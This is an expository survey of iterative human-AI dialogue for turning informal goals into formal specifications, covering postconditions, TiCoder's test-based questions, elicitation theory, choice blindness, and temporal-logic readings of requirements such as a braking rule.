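# Iterative human–AI dialogue for turning informal goals into formal specifications

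## What a formal specification is and why follow-up questions matter

A formal specification is a statement of what a system must do, written in a language exact enough for a machine to check. Programmers write them for software, engineers write them for control systems, and mathematicians use closely related languages to state theorems for proof-checking programs. People almost always start with intent, which is what they want a system to do, including what they have not said or not yet decided. They express it in ordinary sentences, and somebody then has to turn those sentences into exact ones.

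Language models can now attempt to translate informal goals into formal specifications, which researchers call autoformalization. In some systems, the model asks the person questions, and the specification changes with each answer. Drawing out a person's intent by asking questions is called elicitation. The resulting specification may be one the person would endorse after careful review, or it may mostly reflect which questions the model happened to ask and which options it offered. A very small programming task introduces most of the terms needed to distinguish these outcomes.

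### One request, two programs

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, starts from the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list [1,2,3,2,4], one reading keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1,2,3,4]. The other removes every number that occurs more than once and returns [1,3,4]. A typical model writes the first version, so a person who wanted [1,3,4] gets tidy, working code for a different task. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, found this ambiguity in one exercise from a standard programming set, where the intended result was [1,3,4].

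A postcondition settles which reading applies. It is a condition, relating a program's output to its input, that must hold whenever the program finishes. Lahiri's postcondition requires that every number in the result occur exactly once in the input, and that every number occurring exactly once in the input be in the result. The result [1,2,3,4] fails because 2 occurs twice in the input, while [1,3,4] passes. A precondition states what must be true of the input, here that it is a list of integers. If the input is anything else, the program doesn't have to satisfy the postcondition.

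This short postcondition took two attempts. The version that Endres and colleagues counted as correct required only that every number in the result occur once in the input, which is trivially true of the empty list. Lahiri's added condition rules out the empty list but still allows other wrong results. The reversed list [4,3,1] satisfies both conditions, and so does [1,1,3,4], even though the function is supposed to remove duplicates.

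Whether the reversed list is a fault depends on the person. One person will sort the result anyway, so the order doesn't matter to them. Another wants the original order but forgot to say so. A third has never thought about the order and would form a preference on seeing [4,3,1]. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 interactive systems and separated these cases because a question has a different effect in each. It wastes the first person's time, prompts the second to state the preference they left out, and helps the third form one.

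Once a specification exists, a verifier (a program that checks code against specifications) breaks the claim that a program meets it into proof obligations, the statements that must be proved to establish the claim. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A loop adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and the postcondition requires the total to equal n(n+1)/2. The programmer supplies the intermediate claim that after i rounds, the running total is i(i+1)/2. This gives the following obligations.

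- The stepping stone holds before the loop starts, when i and the total are both 0.
- Each round preserves it. Adding i+1 to i(i+1)/2 gives (i+1)(i+2)/2, which is the same formula one step on.
- When the loop stops, i equals n, and the formula has become the postcondition.

If a verifier proves all of these, it shows that the result holds for every n without running the program. The proof doesn't show whether anyone wanted the sum of the numbers from 1 to n.

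### Too strict and too loose

A specification is too strict if it forbids behaviour the person wants, and too loose if it allows behaviour they do not want. Looseness is easy to miss, as another of Lahiri's examples shows. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that finds the common elements of two lists, and expert reviewers labelled it strong. The specification required that every number in the result be in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. It did not require the result to include any of the common elements, so a function that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The corrected specification requires that a number be in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

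An automated test revealed the fault. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, built a tool that uses a verifier to check whether a specification accepts a known correct answer and how many of up to five altered answers it rejects. For the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the correct answer contains 4 and 5, but the specification also accepted [4] alone and [5] alone. It scored 0.6 out of 1. Across the 64 specifications the tool could handle, the scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels, with at least two more exceptions of this kind. One was a specification for the largest difference between two elements of a list, which also accepted any larger number. The tool wrongly rejected a few other specifications because someone had miscopied the tests, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

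Preconditions can also be too strict. Excluding difficult inputs makes a program easier to prove correct, so a poorly designed score would reward specifications that exclude inputs they should allow. *VerusEval* (2026), a test of model-written specifications, guards against this by giving credit for rejecting a wrong output only if the specification allows the input.

### From one test to a complete specification

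Lahiri uses "specification" broadly and counts even a single test as one. A one-line test that [1,2,3,2,4] must give [1,3,4] rules out the common misreading but doesn't specify the result for any other list. Conditions that the program checks as it runs, like the postcondition above, cover every input it receives, but catch an error only when it happens. Specifications in languages such as Dafny can cover all possible inputs, and a verifier proves that the program meets them before anyone runs it. The most complete specifications are written in small languages built for one purpose, and software generates the program from them. Lahiri's example is a system that has produced code for reading 20 standard network formats. A team can specify as much as its reliability needs justify, and Lahiri expects the levels to support each other, with tests checking postconditions and postconditions guiding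 proofs.

At each of these levels, the user still has to judge the specification, because there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user," as Lahiri writes. Code can be checked against a specification, but the specification itself is correct only if it matches what a person meant. Tests and reference programs are stand-ins for that intent, as the miscopied cube shows. Because the user's attention is limited, Lahiri advises focusing it on inputs where plausible programs disagree. TiCoder, a system that asks programmers yes-or-no questions about test cases, is based on this principle.

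### Why errors now collect in the specification

Until recently, a shortage of proofs hid the problem. Experts can verify software by hand, but it takes years, Cade Metz wrote in a New York Times article on start-ups that are applying the methods behind AI's recent mathematical proofs to ordinary software. Verification is now getting faster. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify a collection of security software, for which the verifier discharged 49,280 proof obligations. He estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less human effort than comparable hand verification. The ratio rests on a single comparison, between six weeks of a junior developer's work and about six hours of supervision, so it gives an order of magnitude at best.

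One of his failures was in the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The agent swapped two fields in the formula that derives the session keys, but every proof obligation still passed. The opening handshake seemed to work, but the first encrypted packet failed against an independent implementation. Nobody had specified the order of the fields, so no obligation covered it.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue from their work at a verification company that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and the choice of assumptions. They take an example from *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of models that translate mathematical reasoning into Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The test includes the deliberately wrong step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). One model's translation declared x as a natural number. No natural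 number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is always false, anything follows from it, and the wrong step becomes provable. The checker worked correctly, and the error was in the one symbol of the statement that gave the type of x.

The best measurement of the shift comes from *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which attached verified specifications to 500 real bug reports and feature requests. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of them unaided and about 95% when given a correct formal specification. The specifications also revealed which functions to change, but most of the gain remained after the researchers controlled for this. The model gained nothing when it had to write its own specifications. Only 56% of those passed an audit, and the rest usually failed because they left out part of the required behaviour. The 56% is an estimate, since the auditors were also language models.

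Giving the model an existing program to work from creates a different risk. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models written requirements along with 1,403 C programs, 903 of which were faulty. Some faulty programs passed verification, which showed that their specifications were wrong. Either the specification was too weak to expose the fault, or the model had copied the faulty behaviour into it.

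However, *VeriContest*, a benchmark from May 2026, identified proof writing as the major bottleneck. Given correct code and a correct specification, GPT-5.5 produced an acceptable proof only 13.8% of the time in one try and 48.5% with repeated repairs. Philipp used the same model for part of his work. The likeliest explanation for the contrast is that most of his modules are proved only to be free of run-time errors, which is a much weaker claim than that they compute the right thing. But Ma and colleagues did ask for the stronger kind of claim, and when the specification was given, requiring a verified implementation as well as a working fix lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points. Proofs have therefore become easier to produce in some settings than in others, and where they are easy, little remains to catch a mistake in the specification.

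### What a follow-up question buys

If only the person can judge, the number of questions matters because people tire. Suppose a robot can move at 1,024 speeds, and a person has a highest speed they find acceptable. The 1,024 speeds form the candidate set, which is the set of possible answers to choose from through the dialogue. In each question, the AI asks whether one speed is acceptable. If the person says yes, every slower speed is acceptable too, and if they say no, every faster speed is ruled out.

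An adaptive questioner chooses each question based on the answers so far. It first asks about speed 513, and either answer leaves 512 candidates. It then asks about the middle of what remains, leaving 256, then 128, and so on. Because each question halves the number of candidates, ten questions are always enough to find the limit among 1,024.

If all the questions must be written in advance, a list that is sure to find the limit needs 1,023 questions, one for each speed except the slowest, which is acceptable by assumption. If the list left out speed 700, for example, a person whose limit is 699 and a person whose limit is 700 would give identical answers, because they disagree only about speed 700.

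The size of this gap depends on the kind of question. *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Problem* (2019) contrasts adaptive halving with a scheme that fixes all its questions beforehand. For the robot, the AI could number the speeds from 0 to 1,023 in binary and ask for each of the limit's ten digits, using ten questions and no follow-up. But nobody watching a robot arm can answer such questions, and a person who could would already know the limit and could simply state it. Questions about single cases are useful because people often recognise what they want without being able to state it.

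The saving can also vanish when the candidates get more complicated. For example, acceptability might depend on speed and load together, with a straight line dividing acceptable combinations from unacceptable ones. *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) notes that in two dimensions, an adaptive questioner does no better in the worst case than one that cannot choose its questions. If the combinations lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so learning that one is acceptable doesn't settle whether any of the others are. Real specifications have far more than two dimensions. The comparison of ten questions with 1,023 shows how much follow-up questions can save, but it doesn't predict the saving in a given case.

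### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the person already has an answer and that the candidate set contains it. In the theory of learning by asking, the answers exist before anyone asks. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta describes each answer as "initially hidden" and obtainable at some cost.

The efficient dialogue doesn't reveal when either assumption fails. Ten yes-or-no answers can come in 1,024 different sequences, and each leads to exactly one speed, so no sequence contradicts itself. A person who answers at random still gets a precise limit. So does a person whose real limit depends on whether a child is in the room, which no single speed can express. The wasteful list of 1,023 questions would at least reveal the inconsistency if someone accepted speed 700 and rejected speed 650. Halving saves questions by skipping those whose answers can be predicted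 from earlier ones, but those are the questions that would catch a confused or changeable answer.

Often the person has no answer yet. In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe someone who wants an essay in a "unique tone" but cannot say which tone until they have seen some drafts that are too intimate and others that are too distant. In their simulations, a model that offered concrete options was better at bringing out what the user wanted than one that mostly asked clarifying questions. But they designed the simulated users to be unable to state preferences not yet discovered, so the result illustrates the idea more than it tests it. They also concede that when people begin with no direction at all, the assistant has more influence over what they come to want. Ram and colleagues found that the systems they reviewed almost never distinguish a tentative preference from a firm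 commitment.

A missing candidate is harder for the person to notice. If every program a model generates for "remove duplicates" keeps one copy of each number, the programs agree on [1,2,3,2,4]. A system that asks only about inputs where the programs disagree will then never ask about this list, even if the person wanted both 2s removed. The same problem arises when a system offers several readings of an engineering requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, next, eventually or until something happens. The person can reject all the readings but can't choose one the system hasn't offered.

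### Acceptance and endorsement

A person accepts a specification by approving it when it is shown to them, and endorses it only if that approval lasts after they have seen its consequences and the alternatives. A yes at the end of the dialogue is sufficient evidence of acceptance but weak evidence of endorsement, for reasons psychologists have demonstrated.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and people often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier. So even a yes backed by good reasons may not reflect a settled view. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found that people in Argentina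 were less confident in the altered answers even when they had not noticed the change, and that the manipulation did not shift their voting intentions. This suggests that part of the original view survives, so a confidence rating may provide information beyond the yes itself.

Evidence that people endorse what they approved has to come from showing them what it allows. For "remove duplicates", that would mean showing the person that [4,3,1] and [1,1,3,4] both pass, showing the output under the rival reading, and asking again later with the options in a different order. Reordering the options guards against framing, where how a question is asked and which options it offers affect the answer.

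Experimental economists have run something close to this test on rules for choosing under risk. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, had them choose among lotteries, and pointed out the conflicts. Many revised their choices to fit the rules. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, also let people reconsider choices that conflicted with standard axioms, reasoning that unexamined choices may be mistakes. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), however, describes experiments in which participants often kept the choices that broke the rules and defended them as reasonable. It also reports a criticism that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design may overstate how strongly people favor the rules. A specification corresponds to the rules in these experiments,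 and a person's verdicts on particular outputs correspond to the choices. When the two conflict, either may be wrong, so a fair test of whether the person endorses the specification has to let them change it as readily as their verdict.

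## Yes-or-no questions about test cases in TiCoder

TiCoder, a research tool from Microsoft, asks its yes-or-no questions before it shows the programmer any code. The programmer ends up with code and a small formal specification made of the tests they approved. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues built the tool around Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues then tried it with newer models and with both real and simulated users in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). The real and simulated users did best with different kinds of question.

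### How the loop works

The programmer writes a description of a function and its header (the name and parameters). TiCoder then goes through these steps.

1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests. Each test pairs an input with a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program and records which ones pass.
3. It picks the test that comes closest to splitting the programs in half, and asks whether that test matches what the programmer wants.
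4. The programmer answers pass, fail or undefined.
5. After "pass", TiCoder discards every program that fails the test. After "fail", it discards every program that passes. After "undefined", it discards nothing.
6. It returns to step 3 until it runs out of tests or reaches a set number of questions. It then hands over the approved tests and the surviving programs, ranked by how many of the model's tests they pass.

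"Undefined" is for tests that have no right answer, such as one that gives a square root for -4 when the function doesn't cover negative numbers, or one that passes only if today is Sunday. In a second version of TiCoder, a programmer who rejects a wrong output also supplies the correct one, and TiCoder discards every program that gives anything else.

The score that decides which test to ask about is a simple ratio:

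score = (size of the smaller group) / (size of the larger group)

The two groups are the programs that pass the test and those that fail it. Programs that crash belong to neither. The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if one or both groups are empty. If a test scores s, a pass or fail answer removes at least s/(1+s) of the programs that ran without crashing, which is half of them for a score of 1 and a third for a score of 1/2.

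Fakhoury and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should return true for two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, such as "aa_bb". The model has written three programs and three tests.

| | Test 1 (wrong) | Test 2 (wrong) | Test 3 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A: lets the first run start with a capital | pass | pass | pass |
| Program B: allows more than two runs | fail | pass | pass |
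| Program C: correct | fail | fail | pass |
| Score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Before any questions, the ranking puts A first and C, the correct program, last, because two of the model's three tests are wrong. Tests 1 and 2 tie for the first question. If TiCoder asks about test 1, the answer "fail" removes A. Test 2 then separates B from C, and a second "fail" leaves only C. If TiCoder asks about test 2 first, a single "fail" removes both A and B. Test 2 is the better first question, but it ties with test 1 because the score is based on the number of programs, not on which answer is more likely.

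The example also shows a weakness of the pass/fail version, which saves only the tests that the programmer approved. Here the two useful answers were both "fail", so the only test that could be saved is test 3, which all three programs pass. The code is right, but the saved specification is too loose to exclude the two programs the programmer has just ruled out. The other version avoids this because an output that the programmer supplies becomes a test.

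### Why one wrong answer removes every correct program

Suppose the programmer misreads test 1 and answers "pass". TiCoder discards B and C and keeps A, an incorrect program. If an input has one right output, all the correct programs give it, so they all pass the test or all fail it. A mistaken answer therefore makes TiCoder discard every correct program, no matter how many programs there are.

Lahiri and colleagues state as an invariant that their algorithm never discards a correct program, which holds only while every answer is right. After a wrong answer, the remaining programs all agree on the disputed input, so asking about it again would not help TiCoder choose between them. The programmer might notice the mistake if later answers eliminate every remaining program, or when reading the code. For someone who isn't sure, "undefined" is the only safe answer, and Fakhoury and colleagues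 consider an option to skip a question essential in practice.

### The user study

Fifteen programmers each worked on three short Python exercises, with a limit of 15 minutes per exercise. The exercises were the underscore function; FirstMissing, which finds the smallest number missing from a sorted list; and MaxProduct, which finds the largest product of an increasing run of neighbouring numbers. Each exercise came with a fixed set of five programs, one correct and four faulty, and participants had to say which program, if any, was correct.

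Participants used three assistants. The first showed all five programs immediately. The second asked two pass/fail questions and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third showed the same two inputs without the proposed outputs, which participants had to supply. A Latin square design rotated the pairings so that each person used each assistant once, on a different exercise. The rotation was meant to prevent any assistant from getting the easy exercise or the last turn more often than the others.

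| Average | No questions | Pass/fail questions | Participant supplies output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluation (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Cognitive load (0 to 100) | 45.46 | 28.00 | 29.52 |
| Time (seconds) | 327.7 | 284.15 | 253.88 |

The gain from pass/fail questions was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the smaller gain from supplying outputs was not. Both kinds of question lowered the cognitive load that participants reported on five scales from a standard NASA questionnaire. The differences in time could be chance, but the questions didn't noticeably slow people down.

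The samples are small. If 15 people had used each assistant, every success rate would be a multiple of 1/15, and neither 0.84 nor 0.64 is. The rates would fit 11 successes out of 13 and 11 out of 17, which suggests that the rotation was slightly uneven and that the difference between the two kinds of question comes from a few answers. Lahiri later described the participants as 15 professional developers, but the study lists nine of them as being in academia.

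The 0.84 measures how well people pick out a program that fits somebody else's clear description, not whether the questions help them state or discover their own intent. The exercise behind the underscore function originally asked for a string that "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", which doesn't specify how many sequences there should be. To imitate a user who already knows what they want, the researchers reworded it to specify two sequences and a single underscore, and they answered participants' questions about the tasks. Some of the benefit may also come from having less to read, since participants who answered correctly had only three or four programs left to check.

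### Agreeing with 0, answering 3

In FirstMissing, the count starts from 0, so the right output for the list [1,2,4,6] is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed output agreed with it. Of those who had to supply the output themselves, half answered 0 and half answered 3, the first gap inside the list. Given the size of the study, each half was probably about three people.

Perhaps the proposed 0 helped people understand the task by sending them back to the words "starting from 0", which they would otherwise have skimmed. Or perhaps people tend to accept an output that looks deliberate, and Hall and colleagues' reversed survey answers make that plausible too. We can't tell from this result which explanation is right, because the proposed output was correct. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that participants might not always have caught the mistake if the model had proposed 3, but they didn't show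 3 to anyone.

The underscore exercise offers some evidence that participants weren't just agreeing with the proposed outputs. Both of its proposed outputs were wrong, including one that had the function accept "Hello_world", and everyone who saw them as pass/fail questions rejected them. But the capital letter in "Hello_world" visibly breaks a rule about lowercase letters. An output of 3 would have matched a mistake that half of the other group made without prompting, so some people would probably have accepted it.

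A larger experiment supports the warning. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge postconditions written by language models. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. They also took less time to wrongly accept a postcondition (97 seconds) than to correctly reject one (123 seconds). A single test is easier to judge than a postcondition, so the error rate for TiCoder's questions may well be lower.

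*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also found that people do better when they choose an answer than when they supply one. Its tool, Socrates, asks multiple-choice questions about behaviour, such as whether a table with several rows for the same user should become one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record. Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5% of such questions correctly, against 64.1% when they had to supply outputs for particular inputs. Much of the gap came from image tasks, where supplying an output meant finding and labelling objects in a picture. The researchers made sure that the candidate set always included the intended program, so one of the options was always right. Like FirstMissing, the study therefore doesn't show what people do when the model's proposals are wrong.

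### Simulated users never slip

To test TiCoder on hundreds of exercises, Fakhoury and colleagues used each exercise's hidden reference solution, instead of a person, to answer up to five questions. They took 427 exercises from MBPP, the source of the user study's exercises, and 164 from HumanEval, a similar set. For each exercise, a model generated 100 programs and 50 tests. They measured the share of exercises in which the top-ranked program passed all the hidden tests.

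With GPT-4-turbo on MBPP, the score rose from 69.80% with no questions to 80.71% after one pass/fail question and 83.12% after five. More questions could have raised it to at most 86.88%, because the remaining exercises had no correct program among the 100 and questions can't add one. Across all seven models and both collections, the published results show an average gain of about 26 percentage points after five pass/fail questions and 33.5 points when the simulated user supplied outputs. The abstract reports 45.97 points, which doesn't match these detailed results. One row of the results also looks wrong, because it lists CodeGen-6B, a small model, as solving 48.12% of HumanEval when only 43.55% of the exercises had a correct program to find.

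Giving a model the tests in its prompt was less effective than TiCoder's questions. GPT-4-32k solved 65.25% of HumanEval when it received one of the hidden tests along with the description, and 70.39% when it received all of them. With one pass/fail question, it solved 76.10%. The model could still write code that failed a test in its prompt, whereas TiCoder ran the programs and discarded those that failed.

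In the simulation, supplying outputs worked better than answering pass/fail questions for every model and every number of questions, but in the user study pass/fail questions worked better. The likely reason is that the simulated answers come from a reference solution and are always correct, while real users can make mistakes. An exact output carries more information than a yes or no, so supplying outputs always works better if the user makes no mistakes. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore call their simulated scores an upper bound on what real users would achieve.

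A reference solution also can't reproduce a programmer's uncertainty about what a function should do. In one exercise, the highest-scoring test required a function to return 0 for an empty list. Of 80 programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, so the score was 8/11. The reference solution also crashed, because it divided by zero, so the simulated user answered "undefined" and removed nothing. A real programmer might have wanted 0, or might never have considered empty lists until the question came up. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates the two kinds of result because a reference solution settles questions that a user may find ambiguous.

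All seven models date from before 2025, so the scores are out of date. Richter and Papadakis (2026) report in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved about 93% of a stricter version of HumanEval on the first attempt, without asking any questions. They left the worked examples in the descriptions, while Fakhoury and colleagues removed them. But when they used deliberately ambiguous versions of the MBPP exercises, the same model's score fell from about 80% to 44%. Better models have reduced the need for questions about clear requests much more than about ambiguous ones.

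### When the programs all agree

TiCoder can find an ambiguity only if the model's programs handle it differently. Richter and Papadakis measured how often this condition fails, using three models and ten programs per exercise. On the original MBPP, all ten programs behaved in the same wrong way in 10 to 16% of exercises. On versions that the researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the share rose to between 23 and 55%. One of the original exercises is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs always returned the largest number of any kind, but the exercise's author wanted the largest integer.

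Richter and Papadakis didn't run TiCoder itself. If all the programs agreed, every test would score 0, so TiCoder would still ask questions but have no basis for choosing among them. A programmer who happened to be asked the right question could reject all the programs, which would at least reveal the problem. Other systems ask nothing when the programs agree. In a simulation of one of these, questions raised GPT-4.1-mini's score on the ambiguous exercises from 36.4% to 51.3%. The dialogue ends once the programs agree, whether or not they are right, and in the remaining 48.7% of exercises they all agreed on something wrong.

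Sampling more programs reduces the chance of missing a reading. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it takes about 300 programs per exercise to be 95% confident that the model has less than a 1% chance of producing a new reading on its next try. That is feasible for a ten-line function, but Lahiri lists the cost of sampling for large blocks of code among the method's open problems.

In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) proposes creating the disagreement deliberately. A model first lists the points that a request leaves open, such as whether counting starts from zero or one. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only on that point and looks for an input that makes their outputs differ. The person chooses between the two outputs, and the system stores the choice with the name of the point it settles. Mitsui planted one open point in each of 40 small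 exercises. One model found an input that isolated the open point in 34 exercises, and another did so in 36. When models simply wrote test suites for the same exercises, 42.7% of the suites contained no test that could distinguish the two readings.

This method produces extra questions, since only 37 to 40% of the points that survived the check concerned the planted ambiguity. Some of the others may have been worth asking about, but each would take up a person's attention. Mitsui's experiments involved no users and no comparison with TiCoder. The person is also still asked only about points that the model identifies as open.

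Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, extend yes-or-no questions from single functions to a whole codebase. Their tool, Aporia, asks questions in ordinary language, such as whether a conference website should hide reviewers' identities from authors. It gives arguments for both answers and turns each of the programmer's answers into a set of tests. Fourteen programmers used both Aporia and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same model, and made about three times as many design decisions with Aporia. When they later described their programs from memory, 4.7% of the rules they gave contradicted the code for Aporia, compared with 12.1% for Claude Code. One participant believed that unrelated users could see nothing, but the code let them open the papers.

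People need to know what a program does before they can endorse it, so this result bears more directly on endorsement than picking one program out of five. But nine of the 14 participants said that Aporia had raised considerations they hadn't thought of. Some of their preferences may therefore have formed in response to its questions and the accompanying arguments, and the study didn't check whether different questions would have led to different answers. Participants also rated the tests, the part of the record that a machine can check, as least useful, at 3.3 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the plain-language list of decisions.

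## Choosing among readings of a requirement in temporal logic

TiCoder's questions are about functions that take an input, return an output and stop. A train or an autopilot keeps running, so its requirements mostly specify when things must happen. Engineers state such requirements in temporal logic, which has four main operators.

| Operator | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Always (G) | G shut | The door is shut now and at every later step. |
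| Next (X) | X shut | The door is shut at the next step. |
| Eventually (F) | F shut | The door is shut now or at some later step. |
| Until (U) | shut U stopped | The train does stop, and the door is shut at every step before that. |

The letters G and F stand for "globally" and "finally". Formulas combine these operators with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), so G(moving → shut) requires the door to be shut whenever the train is moving. Of the operators, "until" differs most from ordinary English. A formula stating that nobody leaves until the bell rings requires the bell to ring eventually, while the same rule in English allows for it never ringing.

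This basic version, linear temporal logic, treats time as a sequence of steps. Signal temporal logic, which engineers use for measured quantities such as speed, adds time intervals, so G[0,300] means "at every moment in the next 300 seconds".

Models usually get the grammar of these languages right, but they make more mistakes in translating the meaning of a requirement. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn requirements for robots that work with people into formal queries. Of these queries, 95.8% were grammatically correct, but only 77.8% had the right meaning. A program can catch the grammatical errors, but this pipeline included no person to catch the errors in meaning.

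### Linking phrases to formulas in nl2spec

An early tool, *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), prompts a model to return a formula together with links between the formula's parts and phrases of the requirement, so the user can see where each part came from. One link, for example, connects "do not hold at the same time" to ¬(g0 ∧ g1). The user can add, delete or edit links, and the model then translates the whole requirement again with the user's links in its prompt. The tool queries the model several times per round, scores each link by how many of the runs produced it, and offers the alternatives in a menu.

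Five experts wrote 36 test sentences that they expected to be hard for a model, each with the formula they had in mind. At least nine of the sentences were ambiguous, and a translation counted as correct only if it matched the expert's reading. Codex got 16 of the 36 right at first (44.4%) and 31 after editing (86.1%), with no sentence taking more than three rounds. GPT-3.5-turbo went from 12 to 21. Newer models have made these scores out of date, but the edits show what a user of the method has to do.

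One of the sentences was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The tool's formula was G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. The expert meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), which requires b either now or one step later. Many readers would instead take the sentence to mean that b holds at both of the next two steps. To correct the tool, the user had to write temporal logic, replacing the formula for the second half of the sentence with b ∨ X b. The researchers apparently made these edits themselves, using the experts' formulas as targets, so 86.1% is closer to a simulated user's score than to a real user's.

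Another example from Cosler and colleagues shows how hard such formulas are to judge by eye. For "a holds until b holds or always a holds", the expert wrote (a U b) ∨ G a, and the tool wrote a U (b ∨ G a). The two formulas allow exactly the same behaviour, because if a holds at every step up to some point, and always from that point on, then it always holds. Cosler and colleagues nevertheless present the difference as an ambiguity about where the brackets go, which an edit resolves. If specialists can miss this equivalence, people who often misread temporal logic can't be expected to repair formulas reliably.

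### Three readings of a braking requirement

In 2026, Kang and colleagues proposed that the model offer several readings at once, so that the person compares formulas instead of repairing one. In their example, engaging the manual brake must disable the autopilot. The model offers three formulas, the developer replies that none fits, and a second round follows. The formulas below illustrate such an exchange but are not quoted from the proposal. "Auto" means that the autopilot is on.

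| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| The autopilot is off whenever the brake is engaged. | G(brake → ¬auto) |
| The autopilot is off one step after any moment when the brake is engaged. | G(brake → X ¬auto) |
| Once the brake has been engaged, the autopilot is off for good. | G(brake → G ¬auto) |

Under the first two readings, the autopilot may switch itself back on soon after the driver releases the brake. Under the third, it may never come back on, even if the driver asks for it. A developer who wants the driver to decide has to reject all three, which reveals that the original sentence doesn't specify when the autopilot may come back on.

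In the second round, the model might offer this formula, in which "request" means that the driver asks for the autopilot again:

G(brake → (¬auto U request))

It is closer, but it includes two things that the developer never said. Because U requires the request to happen, a driver who brakes, parks and never uses the autopilot again violates the specification, which is therefore too strict. It is also too loose. If the driver presses the button with the brake still engaged, the "until" part is satisfied at once, and the autopilot may come on while the brake is engaged. A formula without either fault is

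G(brake → ((¬auto U (request ∧ ¬brake)) ∨ G ¬auto))

which has the same "until this, or else always" shape as the nl2spec sentence.

The model has the most influence when it chooses how the options differ. Of the three models that Kang and colleagues tried, one left out duration, so its options could not have prompted the developer to consider how long the autopilot stays off. Others added their own assumptions in the second round. A developer can reject all the options, and in the example, doing so moves the dialogue forward. But the proposal has no user study, so we don't know how often real developers would reject them all rather than settle for the closest one.

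A short list can also leave out many reasonable readings. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) collected every reasonable reading that experts could think of for 121 requirements of a medical ventilator, and one requirement had 64 readings. Models were once poor at finding such readings. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which people judged only 32% of GPT-4's disambiguations correct, compared with 90% of human-written ones.

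Companies already sell a version of this idea. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, the coding tool encodes requirements in logic in the background, looks for any with more than one plausible reading, and asks a two-option question about each one it finds. The user can answer or let a language model choose, in which case no person has even accepted the updated requirement.

### Approving a sentence instead of a formula

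Most people who choose between such options will read them in English, so back-translation turns each formula into an English sentence for the person to judge. The argument for trusting this translation is that a formula has only one meaning, so restating it requires no guessing, unlike translating a loose sentence into a formula.

The best evidence for this comes from *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026). In its system, a model writes a formula and translates it back into a sentence, which the user either accepts or corrects by explaining what is wrong. One user asks for a projector room's blackout blind to remain closed for the next five minutes. The model first writes F[0,300] closed, which it translates back as the blind being closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds." The user objects, and the model replaces F with G without showing the user either symbol.

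On 500 requirements written by experts, the back-translations agreed with expert judgments in 99.5% of cases, while comparing the request directly with the formula reached at most 94.4% agreement. For strong models, the share of correct formulas rose from about 89% to between 98.0% and 99.2%. Most of this gain disappeared when Ye and Yin replaced the corrections with a bare instruction to try again, so the content of the corrections mattered. Very weak models could not use the corrections, and the smallest improved only from 6.8% to 7.8%. Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with users, which they report as further support for the loop's reliability.

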